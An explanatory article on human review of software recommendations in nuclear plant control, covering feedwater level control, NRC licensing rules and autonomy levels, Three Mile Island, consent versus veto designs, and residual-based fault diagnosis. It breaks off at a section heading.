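# Human review of machine recommendations in nuclear plant control

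## How a reactor is controlled and who may act

Human review of machine recommendations lets a nuclear plant use diagnostic software without giving it control of the equipment. The software uses instrument readings to work out what has probably gone wrong and recommends an action. A person vets the recommendation by checking it against other evidence, then accepts, changes or rejects it. The recommendation has no effect on the plant until a person acts on it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors and the people who operate them, calls this arrangement Level 2. At Level 3, algorithms decide and act under human oversight.

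A plant already has automatic controllers, a separate system that can shut the reactor down, and legal rules on who may handle which equipment. The value of having a person check a machine's recommendation depends on how that check fits with them.

In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, pumps drive water through the core under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. The hot water then runs through tubes in a steam generator and heats a separate supply of water around them, called feedwater, which boils into steam that drives the turbine. This is also the main way heat is removed from the reactor, so the steam generator needs a steady supply of feedwater both to make electricity and to cool the core.

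### Three layers of control

*AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026), a paper from the Halden research project in Norway, defines a plant's control loop as the functions that directly influence the plant's state in real time. The loop includes human operators. Bye starts with simple automatic controllers, then adds an automatic safety layer, and then the control room crew.

An ordinary automatic controller holds one quantity near a target by fixed, pre-written rules. The water level in a steam generator is a typical case. If the level drops too far, the tubes may lose their cover of water and overheat. If it climbs too high, the steam carries moisture towards the turbine. The NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Manual*, a training text in its 1998 revision, describes how one common design keeps the level in between. Each steam generator has its own controller, which works automatically from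 15 to 100 percent power and takes three inputs: steam flow out, feedwater flow in, and water level. In simplified form, the controller computes

total error = (steam flow − feedwater flow) + *k* × (programmed level − measured level)

where *k* is the weight on the level term. A positive total opens the feedwater valve and a negative total closes it. The real controller also accumulates the error over time, which allows it to remove small lasting offsets, and its designers let the level term dominate the flow term.

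The controller uses a flow term because level alone can be misleading. When the turbine draws more steam, the water in the steam generator swells briefly and the level rises, even though the generator needs more feedwater. A controller that followed only the level would cut the feedwater flow when more was needed. The designers therefore delay the level signal, so that the flow signals act first and the level signal corrects the result afterwards. An operator can also take over the controller's output and position the valve by hand.

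The crew handles whatever the controllers cannot. Operators watch displays and alarms, follow written procedures for normal and emergency conditions, and switch a controller to manual when it malfunctions. Bye expects most advice from artificial intelligence to enter between the plant's signals and the crew. One use is filtering alarms, since a disturbance can set off so many at once that operators read them as a pattern instead of one by one. Other uses are diagnosing the plant's state and automating some steps in procedures. Bye also outlines software that would bypass the control room and act on the plant directly, though operators could interrupt it.

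The reactor protection system shuts the reactor down, or "trips" it, when a measured value crosses a set limit. It needs no decision from the crew. For the steam generator, the NRC's manual gives these settings, as percentages of the span that the main level instruments cover:

| Measured level | Response |
|---|---|
| 78%, on two of three channels | Turbine trips and feedwater isolates |
| 44% | Programmed level from 20 to 100 percent power |
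| 25%, with steam flow above feedwater flow | Reactor trips |
| 21%, on two of three channels | Reactor trips |

The two-of-three rule guards against the failure of a single instrument. A channel that fails low cannot trip the reactor by itself, and if one fails high, the other two can still trip it. The layers are not wholly separate, because in this design the level control system's instruments also supply signals to the protection system.

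Bye finds it easiest to imagine a learning algorithm in the innermost layer, where engineers can limit it to a few inputs and outputs, test it for that one use, and rely on the safety systems if it fails. To Bye, the protection layer does not seem ready for AI. Engineers have traditionally secured that layer with diverse equipment, analogue backups and formal methods of proof, and the industry has been sceptical of even conventional digital equipment there.

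### What "safety-related" means

Nuclear regulation uses "safety-related" more narrowly than ordinary speech does. The definition is in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the US government publishes online as the eCFR. In the eCFR's *§ 50.2 Definitions*, current to 10 July 2026, the term covers structures, systems and components that must keep working during and after design basis events, the set of disturbances and accidents that a plant's designers have to plan for. The equipment must assure at least one of these functions:

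- the integrity of the boundary that holds the reactor coolant under pressure;
- the ability to shut the reactor down and keep it safely shut down;
- the ability to prevent or limit accidents that could expose people off the site to radiation near the regulatory guideline doses.

The test is whether the plant's safety case relies on the equipment. Many ordinary controllers do not meet this test. For example, the NRC's manual classes the system that dumps surplus steam to the condenser as "control grade" and not required for a safe shutdown.

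Control equipment that is not safety-grade can still cause trouble. The NRC opened a safety issue called "Safety Implications of Control Systems" and had contractors examine the non-safety-grade controllers of four plant designs. Thomas, Whaley and Federico, in *Operational Challenges to Feedwater/Steam Generator Water Level Control*, rank feedwater and turbine control as the top contributors to unplanned outages and forced power reductions. A wrong recommendation about a feedwater valve can therefore send the plant towards a trip, even if the valve is not safety-grade.

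### Who may act

The NRC's rules on operating a reactor build on its definition of "controls". Section 50.2 defines them as apparatus and mechanisms, such as control rods, whose manipulation directly affects the reactor's power level or reactivity. Reactivity is the measure of whether the chain reaction is growing, steady or dying away.

The duties are in § 50.54, which attaches conditions to every reactor licence. In the eCFR text of mid-2026, paragraph (i) says that the licensee may let only licensed operators and senior operators manipulate the controls, apart from listed exceptions. Both need a personal licence from the NRC. A senior operator may also direct the licensed work of others, and paragraph (l) requires the licensee to designate senior operators to do so.

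Paragraph (j) covers apparatus other than the controls that may affect reactivity or power. It allows this apparatus to be manipulated only with the "knowledge and consent" of a licensed operator or senior operator who is present at the controls. A feedwater valve seems to fall under this paragraph because it affects the reactor indirectly, by changing how much heat the steam generator removes and so the temperature of the water that returns to the core. On that reading, someone other than a licensed operator could move the valve, but only with the consent of the person at the controls.

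Paragraph (k) requires such a person to be at the controls at all times while the facility operates. Paragraph (m) sets the minimum shift size. A single-unit site needs at least two senior operators and two operators when the unit is running, and one of each when it is not. Unless the unit is in cold shutdown or refuelling, one senior operator must be in the control room at all times, and a second licensed person must be at the controls. The NRC published this staffing rule in July 1983. Its newer Part 53 framework replaces these fixed numbers with a staffing plan for each design.

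Licences also contain technical specifications, the limits within which the plant must run. In an emergency, paragraph (x) allows a reasonable departure from them when it is immediately needed to protect public health and safety and no adequate action within the licence is immediately apparent. Under paragraph (y), a licensed senior operator must approve the departure before anyone carries it out. The departure would still need this approval if software recommended it and the operator at the controls agreed.

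In these paragraphs, the NRC specifies which people may manipulate the controls, who must consent, and who must be in the control room, but it doesn't mention software. An automatic controller already adjusts the feedwater valve all day under these rules, and nobody regards it as an unlicensed operator, since its response is fixed in advance and the crew can take over. Software that only recommends actions doesn't change who operates the plant, because a licensed person still takes them. The rules are harder to apply when software both selects an action and carries it out.

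### Three Mile Island and the first decision aids

The staffing rule and the first computer aids for operators both followed the accident at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the accident began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, when the main feedwater pumps stopped. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure rose in the primary circuit, and a relief valve opened on top of the pressurizer, the tank that regulates the circuit's pressure. The valve should have closed again but stuck open, while control room instruments indicated that it had closed.

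Coolant was now escaping, and the operators did not know it. No instrument showed the water level in the reactor vessel, because the vessel was always full in normal operation. The operators inferred from a high level in the pressurizer that water also covered the core. Emergency cooling water threatened to fill the pressurizer completely, which they wanted to avoid, so they reduced the flow. They had also stopped the main coolant pumps, which had begun to vibrate. The core overheated and partly melted. The radioactive releases were small, and the NRC reports no detectable effects on health.

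The automatic systems had shut the reactor down and started the emergency cooling. The crew, misunderstanding the state of the plant, then cut off much of that cooling. President Carter's commission of inquiry, chaired by Dartmouth College president John Kemeny, accepted in its *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* that the accident would have stayed "relatively insignificant" if the operators or their supervisors had left the emergency cooling on. But it did not accept that "operator error" was the fundamental cause.

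Their reasons are relevant to any scheme that relies on a person's check. The Kemeny Commission found that key procedures were inadequate, including those for a loss of coolant and for operating the pressurizer. In September 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, another plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor, and the pressurizer level had risen there too. Both the manufacturer and the NRC had disregarded warnings that operators needed clear instructions for such events. Even after supervisors took charge, there were significant delays before they fully recognised the damage to the core. A more senior second reviewer adds little if he reads the same misleading instruments as the first.

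One response was to give operators a better summary of the plant. In November 1980 the NRC approved the safety parameter display system for all nuclear power plants. This screen collects a minimum set of variables critical to safety so that a crew can quickly judge the plant's condition in an emergency. *Safety parameter display systems*, an NRC author's review after ten years, reports that the agency began auditing the installed displays in 1985 and had completed about 50 audits by 1988. About 70 percent of the displays that utilities had declared operational failed one or more basic requirements, although the auditors found no serious safety concerns.

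Another response was to change the emergency procedures. Older procedures were event-based, so the crew had to decide which accident was under way before opening the matching instructions. The crew at Three Mile Island failed to identify the accident. The NRC's *Task HF4*, a programme to upgrade plant procedures, aimed for instructions that let operators control an upset without first diagnosing the event that started it. Such symptom-based procedures begin with what the crew can observe, such as falling pressure or insufficient cooling, and lead to actions that restore the affected safety function. According to the NRC's *Review Procedures for the Evaluation of Procedures Generation Packages*, the agency asked in its August 1982 guidelines that emergency procedures cover a broad range of accidents as well as multiple equipment failures.

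*Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, an early technical report on symptom-based procedures, accepted that they could in theory provide effective guidance but raised the concern that quite different accidents may show the same symptoms. Diagnostic software goes back to naming the cause, so it can distinguish accidents that look alike on the main display, but it can also name the wrong cause.

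### A feedwater reading that is too high

A fault in feedwater control shows the difficulty on a small scale. Suppose, for illustration, that a steam generator at full power sends out 100 units of steam and receives 100 units of feedwater, and that the instrument that measures feedwater flow for the controller begins to read 130. The controller computes a flow error of −30 and starts to close the valve. If nothing intervened, the valve would keep closing until the instrument read 100. The true flow would then be 70, so the steam generator would lose 30 units more than it received.

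As the water level falls, the level term grows and opens the valve again. Because that term dominates, a small flow error should cause the level to dip and then recover. With a large error, the level may reach a trip setting before the correction takes effect, because the level signal is delayed. The false flow reading could also weaken one of the protective trips. The trip at 25 percent requires a signal that steam flow exceeds feedwater flow, and a feedwater reading that is too high hides that difference. If the trip relied on this instrument, the level could fall to 21 percent before the reactor tripped.

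Diagnostic software detects the falling water level, infers that the flow instrument is reading high, and recommends that the operator take manual control and raise the feedwater flow. If the diagnosis is right, this is the correct action because it restores the water level and may prevent a trip.

Now suppose that the flow instrument works correctly but the level instrument feeding the controller has failed low. The display again shows a low level, although the water is not low. The controller has responded to the false reading by opening the valve, so the true level is rising. If the operator accepts a recommendation to raise the flow, the steam generator fills even faster until two of the three level channels reach 78 percent, the turbine trips and the feedwater isolates.

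The two faults require moving the same valve in opposite directions. A wrong choice should lead to an automatic trip rather than damage, if the protection channels work. A trip still changes the plant's state rapidly and places demands on equipment and crew. At Three Mile Island, the reactor shut down as designed after losing feedwater, but a relief valve then stuck open.

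## The line between Level 2 and Level 3

In the feedwater example, the software named a faulty instrument and an operator decided whether to move the valve. If engineers connected the same software to the valve, it could change the flow without waiting for him. Its diagnoses would be just as accurate, but it would act on a wrong one before anyone had checked it. The NRC classifies the first arrangement as Level 2 and the second as Level 3. It defines each level in one sentence, and several plausible designs fall between the two definitions.

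### The NRC's five levels

The levels come from the NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, which Dennis, Lalain and colleagues (2023) prepared and the agency published in May 2023 as NUREG-2261. The plan's purpose is to get NRC staff ready to review AI at nuclear facilities. In shortened form, the levels are:

| Level | Who decides | Use in commercial nuclear activities |
|---|---|---|
| 0: AI not used | No AI involved | No AI or autonomy in systems or processes |
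| 1: Insight | A person, assisted by a machine | AI helps with optimisation, operational guidance or business processes, in ways that would not affect plant safety, security and control |
| 2: Collaboration | A person, augmented by a machine | Algorithms make recommendations that could affect plant safety, security and control, and a person vets them and carries them out |
| 3: Operation | A machine, supervised by a person | Algorithms make decisions and conduct operations that could affect plant safety, security and control, with human oversight |
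| 4: Fully autonomous | A machine, with no human intervention | An algorithm is responsible for operation, control and adaptation that could affect plant safety, security and control, without relying on human oversight |

The higher the level, the less the system relies on people, and the more regulatory scrutiny the NRC thinks it may need.

The scale measures autonomy, which the NRC separates from automation. Automation acts on a specific task by rules that people wrote beforehand, and the NRC's example is the reactor protection system. In an autonomous system, training an algorithm on data about the system determines both when it acts and what it does. A heavily automated plant can therefore be at Level 0. Suppose a steam generator has three feedwater flow instruments and its controller always uses the middle reading. When one instrument starts to read 130 instead of 100, the controller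 ignores it. This is Level 0 even though nobody has to decide anything, because the controller follows a rule that an engineer can read and test in advance.

The NRC itself had some trouble with this distinction. The June 2022 draft of its *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* listed robotic process automation, software that repeats routine steps by fixed rules, as a branch of AI. In the NRC's *Draft Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan Public Comment Table*, which prints the comments on the draft with the agency's replies, the software company DataRobot objected that a person has to define these rules first and that the software makes no predictions. The NRC agreed and dropped the entry. Ross Moore of the reactor developer Oklo thought that Level 4 might blur the same line, since an automated process can also run a machine without human intervention or AI. The NRC left Level 4 as it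 was and pointed to its definition of autonomy.

### Objections to the table, and its status

The levels have no legal force. The NRC calls them "notional", and binding requirements come only from laws, regulations, licences and orders, not from NUREG reports. The agency also said in its replies to comments that the plan is not guidance for applicants. A utility therefore cannot meet a regulation by showing that its software is at Level 2. Rules such as § 50.54, which covers who may operate the reactor, determine what the utility may do.

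The NRC changed little in the table between the draft and final versions. It added Level 0 to a scale that had started at Level 1, and kept the wording of Levels 2 and 3, although commenters had objected to parts of it.

Bradley Fox of NuclearN.ai, which sells AI software to the industry, objected to the word "could". He told the NRC that his company had a product running at Level 1, and that in theory someone could argue that many plant systems affect safety, even search algorithms. In his years in engineering, he said, plant inspectors and others had read "could" in widely different ways. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, also asked the NRC to be more specific. The NRC declined because it could not yet say which applications would need its approval. NEI reported that companies were unlikely to attempt AI applications that need NRC review until they had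 clear guidance. A company that cannot tell Level 1 from Level 2 may therefore leave useful advice out of the control room.

James Slider of NEI also doubted that one criterion was enough. He noted that a lower-level tool might deserve more scrutiny than its level suggests, for example if it models the plant's future behaviour. The NRC largely agreed on this point. It replied that the table describes only autonomy and may evolve, and it added a sentence to the plan about considering "the multiple criteria necessary" to decide how far the regulator should be involved.

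Tyler Cody of the Virginia Tech National Security Institute suggested criteria such as whether the plant's data change over time and whether the algorithm keeps learning in service. When a technician adjusts equipment, the signals that reach a model can change, and the model may no longer fit the plant. Its advice then gets worse even though its autonomy has not changed. The NRC put such concerns in a separate list of technical considerations and did not change the levels.

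The NRC has since used the table without revising it. The agency's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* lists a September 2023 workshop where the table served as a "starting point" for discussing which characteristics of AI matter at each level. In October 2024 the NRC published an assessment that covered its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. The assessment found the existing framework generally sufficient for AI, with some areas where clarification or guidance might help. A working group then took up the question of guidance, and *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) presented the group's status and recommendations in September 2025.

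*FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (Flanders, September 2025) describes how the NRC's own staff should use AI, for instance to review licence applications and draft documents. A reader could easily mistake it for a new edition of the earlier plan, but it gives no autonomy levels and doesn't mention the 2023 table. According to the NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), the agency has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications in response to an executive order of 29 September 2026, but the new term covers the same technologies.

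### What Level 2 asks of a person

Under the NRC's definition of Level 2, recommendations are "vetted and carried out by a human decisionmaker", so the operator must do both. If he opens the feedwater valve simply because the display tells him to, he has not vetted the recommendation. If he checks the diagnosis and agrees with it but lets the software move the valve, he has not carried it out.

Designers can guarantee that the valve stays where it is until an operator moves it, but not that the operator compares the level channels first. The same software could therefore be at Level 2 on one shift and fall short of it on the next, depending on what the crew does. A utility that claims Level 2 is making a claim about its procedures and training as well as its software.

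Read literally, the wording also has the person carry out every recommendation, including those he has found to be wrong. The NRC presumably means that only the person can act on a recommendation. In the control room, Section 50.54 would usually require the "human decisionmaker" to be a licensed operator, but the levels also apply to AI that helps with design, where an engineer would vet the recommendations.

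The phrase "could affect plant safety/security and control" leaves open whether a recommendation must affect all of these or only one. This matters for the feedwater valve, which may not be safety-related but does affect plant control. The NRC did not use the narrower term "safety-related" in the table, so a recommendation about this valve most naturally belongs at Level 2.

The NRC's scale uses consequences (what the output can affect) to separate Level 1 from Level 2, and autonomy (who decides) to separate Level 2 from Level 3. A person makes the decision at Levels 1 and 2, and the output can affect safety at Levels 2 and 3.

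This leaves no clear level for an algorithm that adjusts the heating in the plant's office building without asking anyone. It cannot affect the reactor, so it does not meet the definition of Level 3 or Level 4. Level 1 is the only AI level left, but the NRC labels that level "human decision-making assisted by a machine", and here no person makes the decision. The switch also means that a higher level is not necessarily more dangerous. Bad Level 2 advice about emergency cooling could do far more harm than a Level 3 system that controls a minor drain valve.

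### Measuring the consequences separately

In September 2024 the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the NRC separated the two measures. In CNSC, ONR and NRC's *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), one axis is the amount of autonomy and the other is the significance of a failure:

| | A person decides (Insight and Collaboration) | A machine decides (Operation and Full Autonomy) |
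|---|---|---|
| Failure has minimal or no impact on safety or security | Region one | Region two |
| Failure could significantly impact safety or security | Region three | Region four |

The office heating now falls in region two. The line between Level 2 and Level 3 is now the border between the two columns, and a Level 2 system can fall in region one or three, depending on what its failure could cause.

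The CNSC, ONR and NRC state that their document is neither a requirement nor guidance, and they don't say how to quantify the risk. Risk depends on how likely a failure is as well as how significant it is. The regulators also report in the document that no method currently exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system, so a scale that needed this probability would be hard to use.

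A system in the upper row can still affect safety indirectly. The regulators give the example of AI that analyses a turbine's maintenance data to identify which maintenance items the plant could reduce. Less maintenance could cause more spurious turbine trips and therefore more reactor trips, each of which places a demand on the safety systems. The feedwater adviser is similar while the reactor is at power and the reactor's protection works, because a wrong recommendation should end in a trip. The adviser would move towards region three if operators also relied on it during an accident in which that steam generator had to cool the core.

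For the lower row, the regulators ask whether anyone can verify the output before it takes effect. This is possible in region three. Their examples are tools that help design or maintain safety systems, where engineers may have days or weeks to check the result. An unnoticed error could still do serious damage, and a tool used at several reactors could introduce the same error at all of them. The regulators therefore want a robust verification process for any output in this region.

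In region four, people are less able to verify the output. Verification may be technically possible, but not within a reasonable time. Safety then depends on the AI working properly or on more robust equipment that limits the damage when the AI fails. The regulators suggest AI-optimised control and protection algorithms as possible uses in this region.

The term "reasonable time" is left undefined. For a control room, a natural reading is that the operator must be able to finish checking and still act before it is too late. A later section works out this comparison between time required and time available. A recommendation can pass this test for a slow fault but fail it for a fast one. The flow instrument might drift from 100 to 130 over a week or jump there in a second, and the software might display the same sentence in both cases.

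This test and the columns sometimes classify a system differently. Suppose the software tells the operator to raise the feedwater flow within ten seconds. The operator decides, which puts the system in the left-hand column, but he cannot compare several instruments in that time, so in practice he can only obey or refuse. Now suppose another system announces a valve movement a day ahead and then makes it without asking. The machine decides, but the crew has a day to verify its decision. The regulators describe a transition between the columns in which people may have progressively less time to respond to faults, but they give no rule for such cases. Where the two classifications differ, the verification test seems the better guide, because a decision that a person has no time to check offers little protection.

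The regulators also changed the definition of autonomy. In 2023 the NRC tied it to training an algorithm on data. In 2024 the CNSC, ONR and NRC defined it as the capabilities that let a system respond to situations nobody had programmed or anticipated, and they accepted that autonomy may be possible without AI. A neural network that has been trained, frozen and tested on a short list of known faults fits the 2023 definition if it acts on its own output, but a designer could argue that it is only automation under the 2024 definition. A program that works out new responses from the physics of the plant, without any training data, would fit the 2024 definition but not the 2023 one. A vendor who wants to avoid the Level 3 label therefore has some room to choose between definitions.

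### Consent and veto

Researchers had divided the ground between advice and control more finely long before the NRC did. Sheridan and Verplank, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of underwater vehicles that people operate from a distance, proposed a scale of ten levels. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated it in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). Their version can be set beside the NRC's levels, though the match is only approximate:

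| Level of automation | What the computer does | Nearest NRC level, if the computer uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | 0 |
| 2–4 | Offers a set of options, narrows them down or suggests one | 1 or 2 |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Between 2 and 3 |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | 3 |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | 3 |
| 8–9 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked or only if it decides to | 3 or 4 |
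| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | 4 |

The reactor protection system acts before the crew learns of it, which puts it at 7 or above on the older scale. But under the condition in the last column, the NRC places it at Level 0 because it contains no AI.

Parasuraman and colleagues also divided a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and implementing the action. A designer can automate each to a different degree. At the NRC's Level 2, the software may do much of the acquiring and analysing and may propose a decision, but a person makes the decision and implements it. At Level 3, the machine does both. The NRC's scale therefore has no equivalent to level 5 on the older scale, where a person decides and a machine implements.

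Levels 5 and 6 are often called consent and veto. In both, the computer has selected an action and can perform it, but the person can prevent it. If the person does nothing, the plant stays as it is under consent, while the action goes ahead under veto.

A simple calculation shows what this difference is worth. Let *q* be the share of recommendations that are wrong and *s* the share to which the operator fails to respond in time, perhaps because he is busy with another alarm. Assume that he is equally likely to miss good and bad recommendations, and that he judges the rest equally well under both arrangements. Changing from consent to veto then has two effects:

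additional wrong actions = *q* × *s*

additional right actions = (1 − *q*) × *s*

Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations, 10 percent of them wrong, and the operator misses 20 percent of both the right and the wrong ones. Under veto the machine carries out the 200 missed recommendations, 180 right and 20 wrong, whereas under consent it would carry out none of them. Veto therefore does less harm if a wrong action is, on average, less than nine times as harmful as failing to take a right one.

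The figures are invented, but they show what the choice depends on. Veto is better when the software is reliable and delay is dangerous, and consent is better when a wrong action is much worse than doing nothing. For the feedwater fault, doing nothing may end in an automatic trip, which is unwelcome but which the designers planned for, so veto has limited benefit. The assumptions also favour veto. An operator may well miss more recommendations when several instruments have failed and the plant is in an unusual state, which is probably when the software is most often wrong.

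The time allowed for a veto also matters. In Sheridan and Verplank's version of level 6, the computer informs the person in plenty of time to stop the action, while the 2000 version allows only a restricted time. An operator with half an hour might check the evidence as thoroughly as he would if the action required his consent, but with ten seconds he may only read the message.

### The feedwater fault from Level 0 to Level 4

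At Level 0, the operators see the water level fall or receive an alarm. They work out the cause themselves and take manual control.

Software at Level 1 might sort old maintenance reports and tell engineers which spare flow instruments to order. Its output does not reach the valve or the people who control it. But the boundary is easy to cross. If the software also suggests calibrating the instruments less often and the engineers agree, a drifting instrument may stay in service until it disrupts the controller. This resembles the regulators' turbine example and shows why Fox worried about the word "could".

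At Level 2, the control room display shows the diagnosis and the recommendation to raise the flow. The operator checks the diagnosis against the other flow and level readings. If they support it, he switches the controller to manual and opens the valve. If the level instrument has failed low instead, the check may reveal this before he adds water to a steam generator that is already filling.

At Level 3, the software takes over from the controller, opens the valve and shows the operator what it is doing. The operator can intervene at any time. If the diagnosis is right, the water level recovers sooner because the software does not wait for his approval. If it is wrong, the extra water is already flowing while he reads the display, and he has to reverse a mistake he could have prevented at Level 2.

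At Level 4, the software does the same without relying on anyone to watch it. It might also decide when to start using the instrument's readings again, or adjust its model of the steam generator after the event. At all five levels, a separate reactor protection system could still trip the reactor.

### Three borderline designs

Suppose the display offers a button marked "open feedwater valve to 60 percent" beside the recommendation, and the software moves the valve when the operator presses the button. On a strict reading this is not Level 2, because the operator decides on the action but the software carries it out. But operators who work from screens already move valves by sending commands that other equipment executes, and it would be odd to say that they had not opened those valves.

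One-click acceptance is best classed as Level 2 if the button commands a single action that the operator can see in full and that is fixed when he presses it. If the software then chooses new valve positions as the water level responds, it is making decisions that he never saw, and the design is Level 3. An operator who sets the valve himself has to find the right control and look at its present position, and he may notice at either step that something is wrong. Even a Level 2 button removes these steps. A design that waits for the operator to confirm the readings he has compared would restore some of that effort.

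The legal position may depend on the equipment. For a feedwater valve, pressing the button could count as the "knowledge and consent" that § 50.54 requires. But a licensed operator has to manipulate the control rods, and it is less clear that approving a movement that software selected and executed would be enough.

If the display announces that the software will open the valve in 30 seconds unless the operator stops it, the design is action by veto. It belongs at Level 3 however long the countdown lasts, because the machine's decision takes effect without a person's approval. Silence might mean that the operator checked the recommendation and agreed, or that he was looking at another screen. The record would not show which, so silence is also weak evidence of the consent that § 50.54 requires. A longer countdown makes the design safer by leaving time for a real check, but the operator still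 has to act to stop a mistake. If the recommendation instead lapses after 30 seconds without an answer, the design is compatible with Level 2.

A design is hardest to classify when a single approval covers many later actions. For example, an operator might authorise the software to "manage feedwater flow until the instrument is repaired". If the software then follows a fixed rule that he could examine beforehand, he has done roughly what operators do when they put an ordinary controller in automatic. This is automation, and the approval does little to establish the level of the AI that recommended it. A fixed list of valve movements is similar, provided that he vetted each one and plant conditions still match those he assumed.

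If the algorithm chooses each movement as it goes, the design is at Level 3 from the first movement that the operator has not checked. He has authorized the software to act, but he checked only the evidence available at the time. Suppose he was right about the flow instrument at nine o'clock, but the level instrument fails low at eleven. The software, acting within its permission, raises the flow into a steam generator that is already too full. His earlier check could not catch this error because the level instrument had not yet failed. To stay at Level 2, the software would have to stop before each new movement, show him the current evidence and wait for a new decision.

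## How the software arrives at a recommendation

An operator reviewing a recommendation sees only the result of a series of calculations. Before it can recommend raising the feedwater flow, for example, the software has to detect a problem, determine which readings are usable, identify the fault that explains them and select an action that would help. An error at one step carries into the next, so a recommendation can be wrong even if every later step is performed correctly.

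### From readings to a proposed action

After a fault, a control room crew detects the symptoms, makes sure that a failed sensor is not producing them, diagnoses the cause, mitigates it, monitors the effect and restores the plant. Software that helps a crew with these steps is called a computerized operator support system. *A Computerized Operator Support System Prototype* (Thomas, Boring and colleagues, 2013) describes one that Idaho National Laboratory built with Argonne, another US national laboratory, and modelled on the crew's steps.

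*Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System* (2020) describes a system designed for advanced reactors that has a separate prediction step. The system uses "digital twins", computer models that run alongside the plant. One twin estimates quantities that no instrument measures, and another predicts how the reactor would respond over a short period to a given control action.

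For the feedwater example, the steps up to the recommendation look like this:

| Step | What the software does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Compares readings with expected values | A slow drift stays hidden in the noise, or a normal power change looks like a fault |
| Validation | Checks each instrument against related ones | Two instruments have the same error and agree |
| Diagnosis | Looks for a fault that would explain the readings | The real fault is not among those it considers |
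| Prediction | Calculates the effect of possible actions | The calculation starts from a false water level |
| Recommendation | Matches the diagnosis to a procedure | The procedure relies on a valve that is out of service |

If the software does not detect a failed level instrument, it can calculate correctly and still recommend adding water to a steam generator that is already too full.

In the last step, the 2013 design matches the fault to a computer-based procedure. In one of its two demonstrations, a pump tripped and the software could not identify the cause, so it offered the crew an alarm procedure instead of a specific remedy. This is a sensible response to an unknown fault, but the demonstration did not test real diagnosis because the prototype only simulated its links to the sensor validation and diagnosis modules.

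Thomas and colleagues did not let the system take any control action on its own. But an operator could command it to execute a whole sequence of procedure steps, and could take over at any point. This resembles the borderline design in which one approval covers a fixed list of actions.

### Diagnosis from physical balances

PRO-AID (Parameter-Free Reasoning Operator for Automated Identification and Diagnosis), a diagnostic program from Argonne National Laboratory, looks for readings that are inconsistent with the laws of physics. According to Argonne, the user has to supply only the plant's piping and instrumentation diagram. The program then assembles a model from a library of components such as pumps, valves and heat exchangers.

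Nguyen, Ponciroli and colleagues, in *A Digital Twin Approach to System-Level Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, explain the method and apply it to a feedwater system. The simplest equation is a mass balance. When conditions are steady, the water that enters a section of pipework must equal the water that leaves it. The difference between the measured flows is called a residual:

*r* = measured flow in − measured flow out

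A residual near zero means the readings are consistent, and a larger one means an instrument is wrong or water is escaping. Energy balances check heat in the same way, and pressure models relate the pressure lost along a pipe to the flow through it. The program fits the unknown constants in these models to data from a period when the plant is presumed healthy. If a fault was already present during that period, the program would treat it as normal.

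Older plants often lack the instruments for such equations. PRO-AID fills some gaps with "virtual sensors", values that it calculates from balances elsewhere in the system. Each value depends on readings from real instruments, so the program records which faults would make the value invalid. The value also carries the combined uncertainty of those readings, which delays fault detection.

One residual usually has several possible causes. The program therefore looks at the pattern, or signature, that all the residuals form together.

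#### The feedwater fault as a set of residuals

Suppose, for illustration, that three steam generators draw from a common feedwater line that has its own flow meter. Subtracting the flows to the other two steam generators from the common flow gives a virtual sensor for the third. Let

- *F* be the reading of the flow instrument that the controller uses;
- *V* be the virtual flow reading;
- *S* be the steam flow;
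- *G* be the rate at which the steam generator gains water, calculated from the controller's level instrument and expressed in the same units as the flows.

With the flow instrument reading 30 units too high, *F* has settled at 100 while the true flow is 70. The steam flow is 100, and the falling level shows a loss of 30 units. Three residuals follow:

*F* − *V* = 100 − 70 = 30

*F* − *S* − *G* = 100 − 100 − (−30) = 30

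*V* − *S* − *G* = 70 − 100 − (−30) = 0

Both equations that contain *F* fail, but the mass balance holds when *V* replaces *F*. The flow instrument is therefore probably faulty, with an error of 30. An operator who looked only at the two flow readings would see 100 for both, as expected at full power.

Now suppose the flow instrument works but the controller's level instrument has stuck at 30 percent, while a second level channel reads 50. The controller has opened the valve, and the true feedwater flow is 120. The steam generator is gaining 20 units of water, but the stuck instrument shows no change, so *G* is zero. The two flow values agree, both mass balances are off by 20, and the two level channels disagree.

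A further residual compares the steam flow reading with the steam that the heat from the reactor's water should produce. In simplified form, the five residuals separate four faults:

| Residual | Flow instrument 30 too high | Level instrument stuck low | Steam flow instrument 20 too low | Leak of 20 after the flow instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *F* − *V* | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *F* − *S* − *G* | 30 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
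| *V* − *S* − *G* | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Controller's level − second level | 0 | −20 points | 0 | 0 |
| *S* − steam flow from heat balance | 0 | 0 | −20 | 0 |

Without the heat balance, the last two columns would be identical, and the program could not distinguish a faulty steam flow instrument from a real leak.

The table also shows how the method can fail. If the same cause makes both level channels stick low, they agree with each other and the fourth residual is zero. The residuals then match the pattern for a leak, and the program reports a leak that does not exist. A normal rise in power also makes the mass balances fail without any fault, because the brief swell in the water level gives *G* the wrong sign.

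PRO-AID cannot react to every non-zero residual, so it applies a statistical test to decide whether the recent values have really shifted. A stricter threshold gives fewer false alarms but a later diagnosis. A small fault may also push only some of its residuals over the threshold, and the resulting pattern could match a different fault.

#### Results from a real feedwater system

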